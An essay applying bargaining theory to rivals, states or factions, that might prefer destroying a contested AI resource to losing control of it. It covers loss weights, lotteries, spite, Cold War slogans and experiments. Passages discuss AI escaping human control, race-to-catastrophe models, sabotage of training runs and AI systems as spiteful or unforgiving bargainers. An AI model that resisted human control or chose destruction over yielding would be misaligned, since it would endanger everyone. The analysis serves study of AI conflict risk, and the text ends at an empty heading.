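# Bargaining with actors who prefer mutual destruction to losing control over AI

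## Why rational rivals are expected to settle

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory that studies how parties divide something they all want, and why they sometimes fail to. Economists developed it for barter and wage talks, and political scientists later used it to explain wars. Its best-known result is that if a fight would use up part of what the parties are fighting over, some peaceful division would leave all of them better off than the fight. Rational rivals therefore have good reason to find that division and settle.

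The result assumes that each party counts the destruction as a loss by its own standards, an assumption that writers on war often mention only briefly. It may not hold in contests over advanced artificial intelligence. A government might rather see the world's best chip factories destroyed than see a rival gain lasting control of the AI that runs on their chips, and a faction inside a company might rather wreck the company than hand it over.

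### The disagreement point and the bargaining range

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) gave the outcome in which two bargainers do not cooperate a value of zero for both, and measured every possible deal as a gain over it. Economists now call what each party gets without a deal the disagreement point, and no rational party accepts a deal that it likes less. From a few assumptions about rationality and equal bargaining skill, Nash proved that the two would choose the deal that maximized the product of their gains. If money can change hands freely, both make the same profit.

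John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining covered only cases in which neither party can affect the other's welfare without the other's consent. A buyer and a seller who fail to agree, for example, each keep what they brought. But for rivals with armies, or with the means to sabotage each other, the outcome of disagreement is a fight, which either can force on the other. The political scientist James Fearon started from this situation in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), now the standard account of why wars happen.

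Suppose two rivals have equal chances of winning a prize worth 100 by force, in a fight that destroys 40. The winner collects the remaining 60 and the loser gets nothing, so each side expects 30 from fighting. Any split that gives each side at least 30 is therefore at least as good for both as fighting, and most such splits are better for both. These splits, from 30–70 to 70–30, form the bargaining range. Its width is 40, the amount the fight would destroy. Fearon's example, in which each side pays 20 for an even chance at the whole 100, has the same result.

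Unequal strength shifts the range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting, but doesn't eliminate it. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) uses *p* for side A's probability of winning and *d* for the fraction of the prize that fighting destroys. A then expects *p*(1 − *d*) from fighting and B expects (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). These add up to 1 − *d*, so a deal always has a surplus of *d* to divide. If A has an 80% chance of winning in the example, A expects 48 from fighting and B expects 12. A's share in a deal can then be anywhere from 48 to 88, which is still a range of 40.

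Powell infers that a party that knows exactly what its opponent expects from war will always prefer conceding enough to satisfy the opponent over fighting, however much that takes. In the even contest, it can concede 30 and keep 70, instead of the 30 it would expect from fighting. Against the stronger A, it can concede 48 and keep 52, instead of an expected 12. In both cases it gains the 40 that war would have destroyed.

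Yet wars happen, as do ruinous strikes and lawsuits. Powell calls this the inefficiency puzzle of war, because the parties end up dividing a smaller pie when some division of the larger one would have given each of them more. An explanation has to show what kept them from agreeing on the likely result beforehand. It is not enough that both sides expected to gain from fighting, since two states can each judge a war worth fighting and still do better with such an agreement.

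### Why they sometimes fight anyway

Fearon found that only three things can explain why rational parties fail to settle: private information, commitment problems and indivisible stakes. He considered the third a weak explanation.

Private information means that each side knows things about its own strength or determination that the other does not, and has reasons to misstate them. If both rivals in the example feel sure of victory, each expects 60, and no division of 100 can satisfy both. If each puts its own chances at 70%, each wants 42, which leaves 16 to bargain over. When both are equally confident, a settlement becomes impossible only if each rates its chances above five in six.

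Talking does not reliably solve this problem, because a bluffer and a determined party would use the same words. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the leadership in Berlin discounted it. The problem may be worse when states compete over AI than it was with armies. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* notes that satellite images show roughly how large a data centre is but reveal little about which algorithms it runs.

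A commitment problem arises when both sides want a deal, but it fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers and no sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated meetings don't help, because a gunslinger who wrongly trusts the other is killed and cannot retaliate. Shifts in power create the same problem, because a party that expects to be much stronger next year cannot bind itself to this year's terms.

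Indivisible stakes are things the parties cannot split, such as a throne with two claimants. Fearon doubted that many disputes are like this, because the parties can usually add money or other issues to the deal, take turns, or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did with construction contracts. Powell went further and argued that indivisibility is not a separate cause. Suppose the prize of 100 cannot be split. A coin toss gives each side an expected 50, against 30 from the fight, so a deal that both prefer still exists. But the loser of the toss has no reason to honour it, which is again a commitment problem. Powell's point matters for AI because sole command of a decisive system looks about as hard to divide as a throne, and the loser of a draw would have to accept a permanent result from a winner whom nobody could afterwards hold to any promise.

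Even open information and binding promises do not guarantee a settlement. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Jesse Clifton adds miscoordination to the causes of conflict. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The essay is part of a 2022 series by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*) In his central case, each party commits to a demand before it knows what the other has committed to, and the demands turn out to be incompatible.

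Suppose that each rival in the running example can either hold out for 60 or ask for only 40. If both ask for 40, they split the remaining 20 and get 50 each. If only one holds out, it gets 60 and the other gets 40. If both hold out, they fight and expect 30 each. A rival who thinks the other is more likely than not to ask for 40 does best by holding out. If both rivals think this, they will fight, even though each knows the other's strength and reasons correctly from its own beliefs.

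Better technology for making promises binding does not remove this danger. Clifton warns that it could even increase the danger, since parties who can bind themselves firmly may bind themselves to more. Powell had considered a related idea, which Fearon suggested to him in correspondence, and found it a weak answer to the puzzle. If a peaceful outcome is stable and better for everyone, a theorist still has to explain why the parties would settle into the bad one. That objection has less force against Clifton's case, because his parties reach the bad outcome by guessing wrong about each other rather than by settling into it.

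Clifton believes that these causes, together with a few far-fetched exceptions, cover every way rational parties can end up in a conflict when they would all have preferred some other available outcome.

### The assumption that conflict costs everyone

That definition contains the condition that matters most for threats of mutual destruction. Fearon states the same condition when he says that war is inefficient unless states "enjoy the activity of fighting for its own sake". In his algebra, each side's value for war is its chance of winning minus a cost term, and the width of the bargaining range is the sum of the two cost terms. He assumes both are positive. If one were negative and outweighed the other, there would be no bargaining range.

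In the example, a beaten rival gets zero, and both sides would get zero if the fight destroyed the whole prize. These payoffs make the two outcomes equally bad for the loser. The guarantee of a settlement therefore does not cover a party that would rather see the prize destroyed than let its rival take all of it, even if that party does not enjoy fighting.

One of Powell's historical cases shows how hard it can be to tell whether a party prefers mutual destruction to losing control. On the informational account, Britain in 1939 should have preferred any concession to war once it knew what Hitler wanted. Instead, it became more willing to fight as it learned more. Days before the war Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote of Hitler's designs on land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him." Powell takes this as a sign that something besides missing information was at work,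 and looks to commitment problems, meaning that no concession would have held. That explanation is simpler, but a government that preferred a ruinous war to German mastery of Europe would have behaved in much the same way.

### Losing control to a rival, or to the AI itself

Writers on AI use "loss of control" to mean either that an AI system has escaped its operators or, in the defence sector, that an adversary has taken over one's weapon. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety lab Apollo Research, found both uses when they reviewed definitions of the term. They also found that definitions of the first kind differ on whether people must have no clear way to regain control.

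In bargaining, an actor loses control when a rival gains lasting command of the decisive AI resource. The escape of an AI from all human command is better called loss of human control. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a highly capable AI endangers every other state if the state that has it can no longer control it, and also threatens the survival of that state's peers if it can. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also treats falling behind a rival, losing humanity's future to the machines, and war as three separate dangers.

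Fear of losing control of AI gives rival states a shared reason to pause, but their fear of each other can push them to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, or to pause. A safe win is worth 1. A state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − *W*, where *W* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the benefit the winner keeps. If the AI is uncontrolled, both states lose *C*, which may be larger than 1. Racing carries a 15% risk of that catastrophe. When *C* is high enough, each state does best to pause whatever the other does, but when *C* is low and the two are equally advanced, both race.

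On this scale, defeat is worth at least zero to a state and catastrophe at most zero, so a state never prefers shared ruin to defeat. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses a different ranking. In its games, one state gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. The worst outcome for the other state is that the leader uses this advantage against its sovereignty, which ranks below even preventive war. The two rankings do not strictly contradict each other, since a preventive war need not ruin everyone. But a government that holds the second ranking has a motive for destruction that the first leaves out.

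States are the parties in most of this literature, and they have the widest choice of targets. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a scale of attacks from covert sabotage of a training run (the long computation that produces an AI model) to physical strikes on data centres. Chip production, much of it in Taiwan, is also vulnerable. Companies and the factions within them lack military force, but directors, investors and staff can ruin a firm by dismissing its leaders, withdrawing their money or walking out. AI systems may also become parties, and Clifton wrote his list of causes with them in mind.

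In any of these contests, mutual destruction means that the contested resource is ruined for all parties. It need not involve human extinction or even a war, but the destroyer must also lose something. Wrecking a chip factory that supplies both sides meets this condition immediately, while sabotaging a rival's training run does not, because the saboteur loses nothing until the rival retaliates in kind.

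## What it means to prefer destruction to losing control

A government that wrecks a chip factory it also depends on harms itself to keep the factory out of its rival's hands. One scale for comparing such sacrifices assigns 1 to having control of the decisive AI resource, 0 to mutual destruction, and −*L* to losing control, where *L* is the party's loss weight. A party prefers destruction to losing control exactly when *L* is above 0. This scale and the arithmetic below that uses it are illustrations, not findings from the literature.

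The 0 and the 1 are conventions, like 0 and 100 on the Celsius scale, and only *L* varies between parties. If *L* is 2, the drop from destruction to defeat is twice as large as the drop from control to destruction. If *L* is negative, the party prefers defeat to destruction. In the earlier example of a prize worth 100, *L* is zero because defeat and total destruction are equally bad.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) used nearly the same scale for teams racing to build the first AI. Success is worth 1 to a team, an AI disaster 0, and another team's success 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. They considered only values of *e* from 0 to 1. If *e* is above 1, a team prefers a disaster to a rival's success, a case they left "beyond the scope of the current paper". Since *L* equals *e* − 1, their model excludes positive values of *L*.

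An actor can accept a high risk of ruin without preferring ruin. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that advanced AI is unsafe but are more afraid that the other will get it first. According to the essay, states keep racing because they see certain defeat and lost sovereignty as worse than a probable catastrophe. Rendall and colleagues also think officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing human control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

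Neither case requires a positive *L*, which would mean preferring certain ruin to certain defeat. Suppose a government rates ruin at 0, defeat at 0.5 and victory at 1. If it has an equal chance of winning or losing a race that ends without disaster, that race is worth 0.75 to it on average. It would therefore accept up to a one-in-three risk of disaster to avoid certain defeat, even though it would much rather lose than see everything destroyed.

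### When both sides would accept a draw

Suppose only one party can have control, and the two consider drawing lots for it. A party with a chance *p* of winning has an expected payoff of *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*, which is at least as good as destruction when *p* is at least *L*/(1 + *L*). A party would therefore accept a fair coin toss only if its *L* is 1 or less.

Two rivals with loss weights *L*₁ and *L*₂ can agree on a lottery only if the chances they need add up to no more than 1:

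*L*₁/(1 + *L*₁) + *L*₂/(1 + *L*₂) ≤ 1

Multiplying out the fractions and cancelling leaves *L*₁ × *L*₂ ≤ 1, so a lottery that both accept exists only if the product of their loss weights is at most 1.

| A's loss weight | B's loss weight | Chance A needs | Chance B needs | Lotteries both accept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/3 | 1/3 | A's chance anywhere from 1/3 to 2/3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Only a fair coin |
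| 2 | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | None |
| 3 | 0.25 | 3/4 | 1/5 | A's chance from 3/4 to 4/5 |

As the last row shows, a party that intensely dreads losing can still strike a deal with a rival that minds much less, but the deal has to favor the first party. This gives each party a reason to exaggerate how much it dreads losing. If A's true loss weight is 0.5 but B believes it is 3, B has to offer A at least a three-in-four chance of winning, when one in three would have been enough.

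The case where both weights are 2 is consistent with Powell's argument that states always have some agreement they prefer to war, even over something indivisible, because his proof assumes that the war has a winner. The proof compares a war with a lottery that gives each side the same chance of winning but avoids the damage of fighting. Defeat is equally bad either way, so *L* drops out of the comparison, and both sides prefer the lottery however much they dread losing. If disagreement instead ruins the resource for everyone, neither side has a chance of winning that a lottery could match, so the proof no longer guarantees an agreement that both sides prefer.

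Dread of defeat can help the parties settle when the alternative to a deal is a fight. In the example with even odds and a fight that destroys 40 of the 100, suppose each side rates defeat at −20 instead of zero. Fighting is then worth 20 to each side rather than 30, so the range of splits both would accept widens from 30–70 to 20–80. The same dread makes a settlement harder when the prize is indivisible and either side can wreck it. Its effect therefore depends largely on what the parties would do if talks failed.

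### After the draw

Even when both rivals find the odds favorable, one of them will lose the draw. The loser then gets −*L* if it honors the deal, but it can still get 0 by destroying the resource. As with Powell's coin toss, the deal is worth little unless something binds the loser to it.

The problem is worse for parties with a positive *L*. In Powell's case the loser might fight because it could still win, but here the loser would destroy the resource only to escape the result, with no hope of gaining it. If both rivals have an *L* of 0.5, a fair coin toss is worth 0.25 to each. But if each expects the loser to destroy the resource, neither can expect to enjoy a win, and the toss is worth no more than destruction.

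For a draw to be enforceable, the loser's means of destruction would have to be removed beforehand, or a third party would have to hold the resource until they are gone. The dangerous period may be short, and a winner with lasting command could probably protect the resource after it.

### Two ways to make a deal possible

The parties can use guarantees to make losing less bad. If both loss weights (*L*) fall from 2 to 0.5, a lottery becomes acceptable, but its loser would still rather destroy the resource than honour the result. The loser stops having a reason to destroy it only when *L* falls to 0 or below. A guarantee that makes defeat less bad but still worse than destruction can therefore get the parties to sign a deal that one of them will later want to break.

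They can also look for a third outcome, such as one in which nobody takes control. Suppose both rivals have an *L* of 2 but rate a world in which neither has the decisive system at 0.3. Both then prefer that world to destruction, even though they still prefer destruction to losing.

Each side would still prefer to have control, and might break the arrangement to get it. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, examines when a mutual pause between two states can hold. A state that breaks the pause alone wins if it keeps its AI under control, and brings disaster on everyone if it does not. The state weighs that gamble against continuing the pause. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk of disaster is enough to deter the state. How bad losing would be does not affect the decision, because a state that breaks the pause while its rival keeps to it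 does not expect to lose.

That result holds when each side is sure that the other will keep to the pause. Otherwise, *L* matters a great deal. Suppose a mutual pause is worth 0.9, the risk of disaster is 20%, and each side is equally likely to win if both race. A party with an *L* of 0 should then keep pausing if it is at least 80% confident that its rival will too. With an *L* of 2, it needs to be about 92% confident.

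*Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about companies whose advances add to a danger they all share. When that danger is large compared with profits, each company would stop if and only if its rivals did. If they cannot monitor one another well, they end up in a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the others will stop first.

### Five reasons for the same threat

A party that says it would rather destroy a resource than let a rival have it may fear for its survival, want to hurt the rival, or hold something sacred. Its leader may also have a personal reason to avoid defeat, or the party may be bluffing. Removing the threat would take something different in each case.

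When a party fears for its survival, *L* depends on what it believes about its rival. *Demonstrating Restraint* uses "trampling" for the case in which the United States gains a decisive strategic advantage through AI and uses it to threaten another country's survival. *L* is lower if other governments doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get it, or that it would want to trample them, or if they expect any American lead to be temporary.

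A state's beliefs about its rival can determine whether it prefers destruction to losing control. Suppose it values destruction at 0, being trampled by a dominant rival at −3, and living unharmed under one at 0.5. If it puts the chance of being trampled at 25%, losing control is worth −0.375, so it prefers destruction. At 10%, losing control is worth 0.15, so it prefers that to destruction. The preference reverses at about 14%. The best evidence that a threat comes from fear is therefore that it weakens when the rival makes a sacrifice to show restraint and strengthens when the rival behaves aggressively. A threat that stays the same whatever the rival does probably comes from something other than fear.

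A spiteful party counts its rival's loss as its own gain. Reassuring it about its own safety does not help, and it would accept losses to hurt the rival even in disputes where it had nothing to fear. Its past conduct in small disputes is therefore good evidence of spite. It should also care who wins, and might let a third party take control, at no benefit to itself, to keep the rival from getting it.

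Parties that hold something sacred, such as a holy place or national independence, refuse to trade it for ordinary goods. One sign is that offering them more makes no difference or offends them. This attitude can also develop during a dispute. Powell cites work by Hassner, who found that people increasingly see disputed territory as indivisible as the dispute persists, and by Goddard, who traced the same perception to how parties justify their claims while bargaining. A party that starts calling something sacred only after talks have begun may still be sincere.

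When a leader has a private stake in staying in power, the positive *L* may belong to the leader alone, not to the country or company. Defeat could mean prison or death for a ruler, or dismissal for a chief executive, while most of the harm from destruction would fall on other people. One sign of this is that ministers, generals or board members would accept terms that the leader rejects. Another is that the threat fades once the leader has a safe way out.

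A bluffer has an *L* of zero or below but claims that it is positive, because a rival that believed the claim would offer better terms. Preparations to carry out the destruction are stronger evidence of an actor's preference than its statements, though a determined bluffer may make them too. The surest evidence is what the actor does when the rival refuses to yield, but by then it may be too late for that evidence to be useful.

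A single offer could separate several of these motives. Suppose the rival proposes to take control but guarantees the losing side's safety, and the losing side fully believes the guarantee. A frightened party should accept, and so should most bluffers. A party that refuses may be spiteful, may hold control itself sacred, or may have a leader whom the guarantee does not cover. In practice, few such guarantees are believable and governments usually have mixed motives, so a refusal would rarely show which motive was behind it.

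### "Better dead than red"

The best-known statement of a positive *L* is the Cold War slogan "better dead than red", which spread in the United States in the late 1950s and meant that death was preferable to communist rule. The nuclear disarmament movement adopted the opposite slogan, "better red than dead".

Some people apparently meant the first slogan literally. The philosopher Bertrand Russell recalled a BBC discussion with Eleanor Roosevelt, the former First Lady, in a passage from his autobiography that appears on the website *Bertrand Russell Quotes*. To his horror, she said she would rather the human race be destroyed than succumb to communism. Russell held the opposite view, so this is an opponent's recollection. If his account is accurate, her preference meets the definition and is more extreme than it requires, since mutual destruction need not kill everyone.

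Polls are harder to interpret. During the Berlin crisis, Time reported a Gallup poll that asked people in Britain whether they would rather be Red than dead. 31% chose Red, 21% chose nuclear war, and 48% refused to answer what Time called a "loaded question". An online exhibit on civil defence, *Better Dead Than Red*, reports that 82% of Americans preferred nuclear war to communism in 1961, but it doesn't identify the pollster or give the question. The meaning of such answers also depends on whether people expected to survive. Only 3% of Britons thought they had a good chance of living through an all-out nuclear war. Someone who chooses war expecting to survive and win prefers a victory with heavy losses to defeat, and may have a negative *L*.

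A second confusion is over whose death the slogan refers to. In a passage on the quotation site WIST, the political theorist Hannah Arendt wrote that risking one's own life for one's country's freedom is very different from risking the existence of the human species. She found it hard not to suspect the slogan's defenders of "bad faith", though she did not think reversing the slogan made it any truer. Her distinction matters for measuring *L* because someone can sincerely prefer dying to living under a foreign ruler without wanting everyone else to die too.

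People on both sides of the argument also disagreed about how long defeat would last. *Quick and the Dead*, an article from the period, describes Russell's disarmament campaign as willing to risk "temporary dominance by the Soviet Union". A temporary defeat leaves something to hope for, so *L* is probably below 0. The American philosopher Sidney Hook (1962) thought defeat would be permanent. Resistance to Hitler had relied on countries that were still free or still hostile to him, but a communist government with a monopoly of nuclear weapons could order a community to hand over its whole resistance movement or face immediate destruction. The prospect of a decisive lead in AI raises the same question, because a state that expects to catch up later has much less reason to prefer ruin now.

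Yet Hook called the view that the West had to choose between war and surrender "patently absurd", since under the existing stalemate it was neither at war nor under communist rule. Another contributor to the same symposium, *The Cold War and the West* (1962), dismissed both slogans, conceding that the West might one day face the extreme choice but seeing no point in making it in advance while other courses of action remained. When the diplomat George Kennan endorsed "Red than dead" in an interview, *Civil Defense*, an article on the debate over fallout shelters and similar protection, replied that it had so far been possible to remain free and avoid a nuclear war.

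In the model's terms, these writers pointed to a third outcome that both sides rated above 0. They were right about the Cold War, at least as it turned out. But *L* still matters when there is a third outcome. If a government announced that it would always choose surrender over war, its rival would have less reason to accept the stalemate.

### Pure spite and unforgivingness

Clifton also considered some conflicts outside his list of causes, in which there is no outcome that every party prefers to fighting. His two examples are pure spite and unforgivingness, and neither is quite the same as a positive *L*.

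A purely spiteful agent acts as if it wants to make another agent as badly off as possible. If its rival would rather lose than see everything destroyed, destruction is the rival's worst outcome, so the spiteful agent prefers it to every other outcome, including taking control itself. The scale assumes that control is worth more than destruction, so it cannot represent such an agent.

If the rival has a positive *L*, though, its worst outcome is losing control, and the spiteful agent's best outcome is taking control from it. The spiteful agent's loss weight is then 1 divided by the rival's, so the product of the two is exactly 1. This means there is one lottery that both consider exactly as good as destruction, and none that both prefer to it.

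An unforgiving agent would rather punish its counterpart indefinitely than accept anything but its own preferred settlement. If the punishment is to wreck the contested resource, the agent rates every other settlement below 0, including shared control and a mutual pause, so offering it a third outcome will not work. By contrast, a party with an *L* of 2 may accept a pause. Clifton notes that when two unforgiving agents want different settlements, they behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, although neither chose to make one.

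### How rare such preferences are

Clifton calls the two extreme cases "prima facie quite unlikely", and there is some reason to think a positive *L* is unlikely too. Most of the motives behind it depend on circumstances. A frightened government can become less frightened, and the generals who would have to carry out the order may not share their leader's fear of prison. Threats of ruin are also useful, so many of them must be exaggerated. The Cold War evidence consists mostly of slogans, remarks and poll answers from people who did not have to make the choice.

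Even a weaker form of this preference can do damage. Clifton treats his extreme cases as one end of a spectrum of conflict-prone preferences, which also includes milder spite and a taste for risk. The milder preferences still leave some settlements that all parties prefer to conflict, but fewer of them. A mildly spiteful party, for instance, still suffers from a fight but takes some satisfaction in the rival's suffering, which offsets part of its own loss.

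The range of acceptable lotteries also shrinks as loss weights rise. If two rivals both have an *L* of 0.1, each needs only a 9% chance of control, and the lotteries acceptable to both span 82 percentage points. At 0.5 they span 33 points, and at 0.9 only 5. When the range is narrow, a small error can ruin the deal. If A believes that B's loss weight is 0.7, it may offer B a 42% chance and expect B to accept. But if the true figure is 0.9, B needs 47% and would rather destroy the resource than take the offer.

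Dangerous behaviour also begins well before *L* becomes positive. Armstrong and colleagues found that lower enmity always reduced the risk of disaster in their model. In a race where skill and cutting corners on safety matter equally, two teams that do not know how capable either team is take full precautions at an enmity of 0.5, and there is no disaster. At an enmity of 1, where *L* is zero, the risk is 50%. Extending their formula to an *L* of 2, beyond the range they studied, gives 83%, so more than half of the increase comes before either team prefers disaster to defeat.

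Another model, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, concerns states deciding whether to use a technology before they have learned to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately adversarial, the trailing state does not use it unless it catches up with the leader. If they are strongly hostile, a trailing state that is capable enough may use it while still behind.

There is similar evidence from an experiment, although it concerns unsafe racing rather than deliberate destruction. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. They concluded from the experiment and an accompanying model that unsafe choices can result from early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, not just from a taste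 for risk. Fear of losing affected participants' choices even though nobody's country or survival was at stake.

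## Spite: paying to make a rival worse off

A party is spiteful if it values a rival's loss in itself. Clifton's purely spiteful agent wants little else, but most spite is milder. The spite weight, *s*, is the most a party would give up of its own gain to take one unit from its rival. A party with an *s* of 0.5 would give up 40 units, but not 60, to take 100 from its rival.

Motives other than spite can also lead people to accept a loss to harm a rival. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* (Watson, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes spite from punishment meant to deter, where the harm is a means to an end. People who punish to deter should lose interest if the harm could not change what anyone does later. Vengeful people would still want to do it, which is why *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton) counts vengefulness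 as a form of spite. An envious party minds that its rival has more, and should stop once the two are level. A party that cares about its standing wants to be ahead, and would be as glad to rise as to see the rival fall.

Spite, punishment and envy are hard to tell apart from outside. Watson and colleagues compare two experiments in which an animal could cut off its partner's access to food. Chimpanzees mostly did this after a theft, which looks like punishment. Capuchin monkeys did it when the partner had more, regardless of how the partner got it. Watson and colleagues call the monkeys' behavior spite, though it seems at least as close to envy.

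When there are only two parties, spite and concern for standing can be mathematically identical. If a party's own share is *x* and its rival's is *y*, a spiteful party's utility is *x* − *sy*, where *s* is the strength of its spite. This equals (1 − *s*)*x* + *s*(*x* − *y*). When *s* is below 1, that is also the utility of a party that cares partly about its own share and partly about its lead. The bargaining results below therefore hold for both motives.

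### How spite changes the bargaining range

Like the scale for *L*, the model here is an illustration. Take the earlier fight with even odds over a prize of 100, which destroys 40, and suppose that A has an *s* of 0.5 and B has none. On average, the fight leaves each side 20 worse off than an even split would. A takes satisfaction worth 10 in B's loss, so it counts itself only 10 worse off. Each point A concedes in a deal now counts as a loss of 1.5 to A, 1 for the point itself and 0.5 for B's gaining it. A will therefore go no more than 6.7 points below an even split. Both sides would accept a deal that gives A between 43 and 70, compared with between 30 and 70 without spite.

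More generally, suppose the prize is worth 1, A wins a fight with probability *p*, and fighting destroys a fraction *d*. A accepts a deal only if its share is at least

(1 − *d*)*p* + *d* × *s*/(1 + *s*)

The first term is what A expects to get by fighting, and the second is the extra share it demands because of spite. B's minimum has the same form, with 1 − *p* in place of *p* and B's own spite weight.

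A moderately spiteful party gets better terms. If the two sides in the example divide the gains as Nash predicted, A receives about 57 instead of 50. A gets the larger share only if B believes that A is spiteful, so a party can gain by faking spite, as it can by faking dread of losing.

The two minimums fit within the prize only if the product of the two spite weights is at most 1. If both parties in the example have an *s* of 0.5, A's share can be anywhere from 43 to 57. If both have an *s* of 1, they can agree only on an even split. If both have an *s* of 2, each demands at least 57, so they cannot settle. This condition does not depend on the odds or the damage, so making the fight more destructive would not help two such parties agree. Spite on one side alone never rules out a deal, because as A's spite grows, its minimum only approaches 70, the most that B would concede.

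When a fight destroys everything, A's minimum becomes *s*/(1 + *s*), and *s* has the same effect as *L*. When someone can win the fight, dread of defeat widens the bargaining range, as the earlier example showed, but spite narrows it, because a spiteful party also resents whatever its rival gets from a deal.

### Refusing money to punish a greedy offer

The ultimatum game is the simplest test of whether people will destroy a prize they could have shared. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money. The other accepts or rejects the proposal, and if they reject it, neither gets anything. This is the model with total destruction, so a responder with spite weight *s* should refuse any offer below *s*/(1 + *s*) of the money. For example, refusing 30 out of 100 implies an *s* above 0.43.

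Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, used results from ultimatum games that Roth and colleagues ran in four countries, mostly with about $10 at stake. He looked only at the last of ten rounds, when players had had time to learn. Responders accepted all 37 demands for about half the money, 55 of the 67 demands for around $6, and 17 of the 26 demands for $6.75 or more.

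A fixed amount of spite cannot explain these results. Levine calculated that the most common type of player would need an *s* of about 0.43 to account for the refusals of offers of about $3. But players that spiteful would have preferred to demand $7 themselves, and this group demanded about $6. He therefore let each player's attitude depend partly on how kind or spiteful the opponent seems, so that a greedy demand can make even a fairly mild person hostile.

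With this change, one set of values that fitted the games gave 20% of players a spite weight of 0.9 and 52% a weight of 0.22. The other 28% were altruists, who valued a dollar for the other player at 29 cents. These weights are all before any adjustment for the opponent. Levine set the altruists' value using the final move of another game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to grab a growing pot or pass it on. He then tested the whole set on the earlier moves. On average, players' choices cost them about 1.5 cents per game compared with the best choices in his model, while the figure was 14.5 cents if he assumed they were selfish.

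Two of the most spiteful people in these estimates could still make a deal, since 0.9 × 0.9 is 0.81, which is below 1. But in the running example they could agree only on splits between about 49 and 51, so almost any misjudgement would end in a fight. Levine assumed that nobody cares more about another player's money than about their own, which rules out an *s* of 1 or more. The data offer some support for this, because a responder with an *s* well above 1 would have refused an even split, and none did. But an even split is also a friendly offer, so this is weak evidence of how people would treat an enemy.

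### Burning other people's money

A refusal in the ultimatum game may be a protest against an unfair offer. Later experiments let people destroy money when nobody had made them an offer. In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, Zizzo and Oswald (2001) put 116 people into groups of four and had them place bets. Two members of each group also received gifts because their surnames came first in the alphabet. The favoured pair averaged about £11 each, and the others about £6.

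Each participant could then pay between 2 and 25 pence per pound to "burn" the others' money. In the main sessions 62.5% did so, and participants lost 48.7% of their earnings on average. The amount burned hardly changed with the price until the price reached 25 pence. Someone who pays 25 pence per pound purely out of spite has an *s* of at least 0.25.

But much of the burning had other motives. Most participants destroyed at least as much of the richest player's money as of the next richest player's. Those without gifts cared whether the others deserved their money, and those with gifts seem to have burned others' money partly because they expected others to burn theirs. In *Fear the Evil Eye*, Zizzo later ran a version in which only one randomly chosen person's decision took effect, so retaliating in advance was pointless. Almost half still burned money, but they eliminated only about 23%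 of the others' earnings.

In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh (2008) designed a "joy-of-destruction" game to remove inequality as a motive. They paid 40 students at Tilburg University to evaluate magazine advertisements, and after each round let them destroy up to 80 cents of an anonymous partner's income at no cost to themselves. Students destroyed something in 8.5% of decisions when the partner could see what they had done, and in 39.4% when random losses could also have explained the missing money. Students who had received less work, and so less pay, did not destroy noticeably more.

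When destruction is free, choosing it shows at most that *s* is above zero. In a one-shot game run by Abbink and Herrmann, participants could pay one unit to destroy five of another player's. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, a review by Jeon and Mago (2026), reports that 25.8% of participants paid when they could hide their responsibility and 10% when they could not. Anyone who paid out of spite alone had an *s* of at least 0.2.

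Many of them may have acted out of fear, though. Of those who destroyed under cover, 56.3% expected their partner to do the same. The clearest evidence comes from games in which one player can disable the other. In an experiment by Abbink and de Haan that Jeon and Mago describe, a player could pay to wipe out a partner's earnings and remove any chance of retaliation. The rate of destruction was 77.8% when both players had this option and zero when only one did. Simunovic and colleagues found a similar gap: about half of participants struck when both players could, compared with 4% when only one could. When the experimenters added a defence against attack, most of those who had struck chose the defence instead.

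In two other experiments, where only one side could do harm, 11% and 15.5% of participants did so. Pure spite towards a stranger therefore seems real but uncommon, though fear of someone else's spite can lead most people to choose destruction.

Estimates are higher when researchers pool games with mixed motives. *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) combined 95 studies with 24,086 participants and found that people destroyed others' income in about 30% of cases where they could. It found no sign that journals had favoured studies with more destruction.

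The games' design may still exaggerate spite. Watson and colleagues point out that many of the games let participants only do harm or do nothing, and that some people may choose harm because it is more interesting. In their online experiment, 346 participants could spend points to raise or lower a partner's score by three times the amount spent. Participants tended to be generous, but less so after hearing that others had been spiteful than after hearing that others had been generous.

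### From small stakes to catastrophic ones

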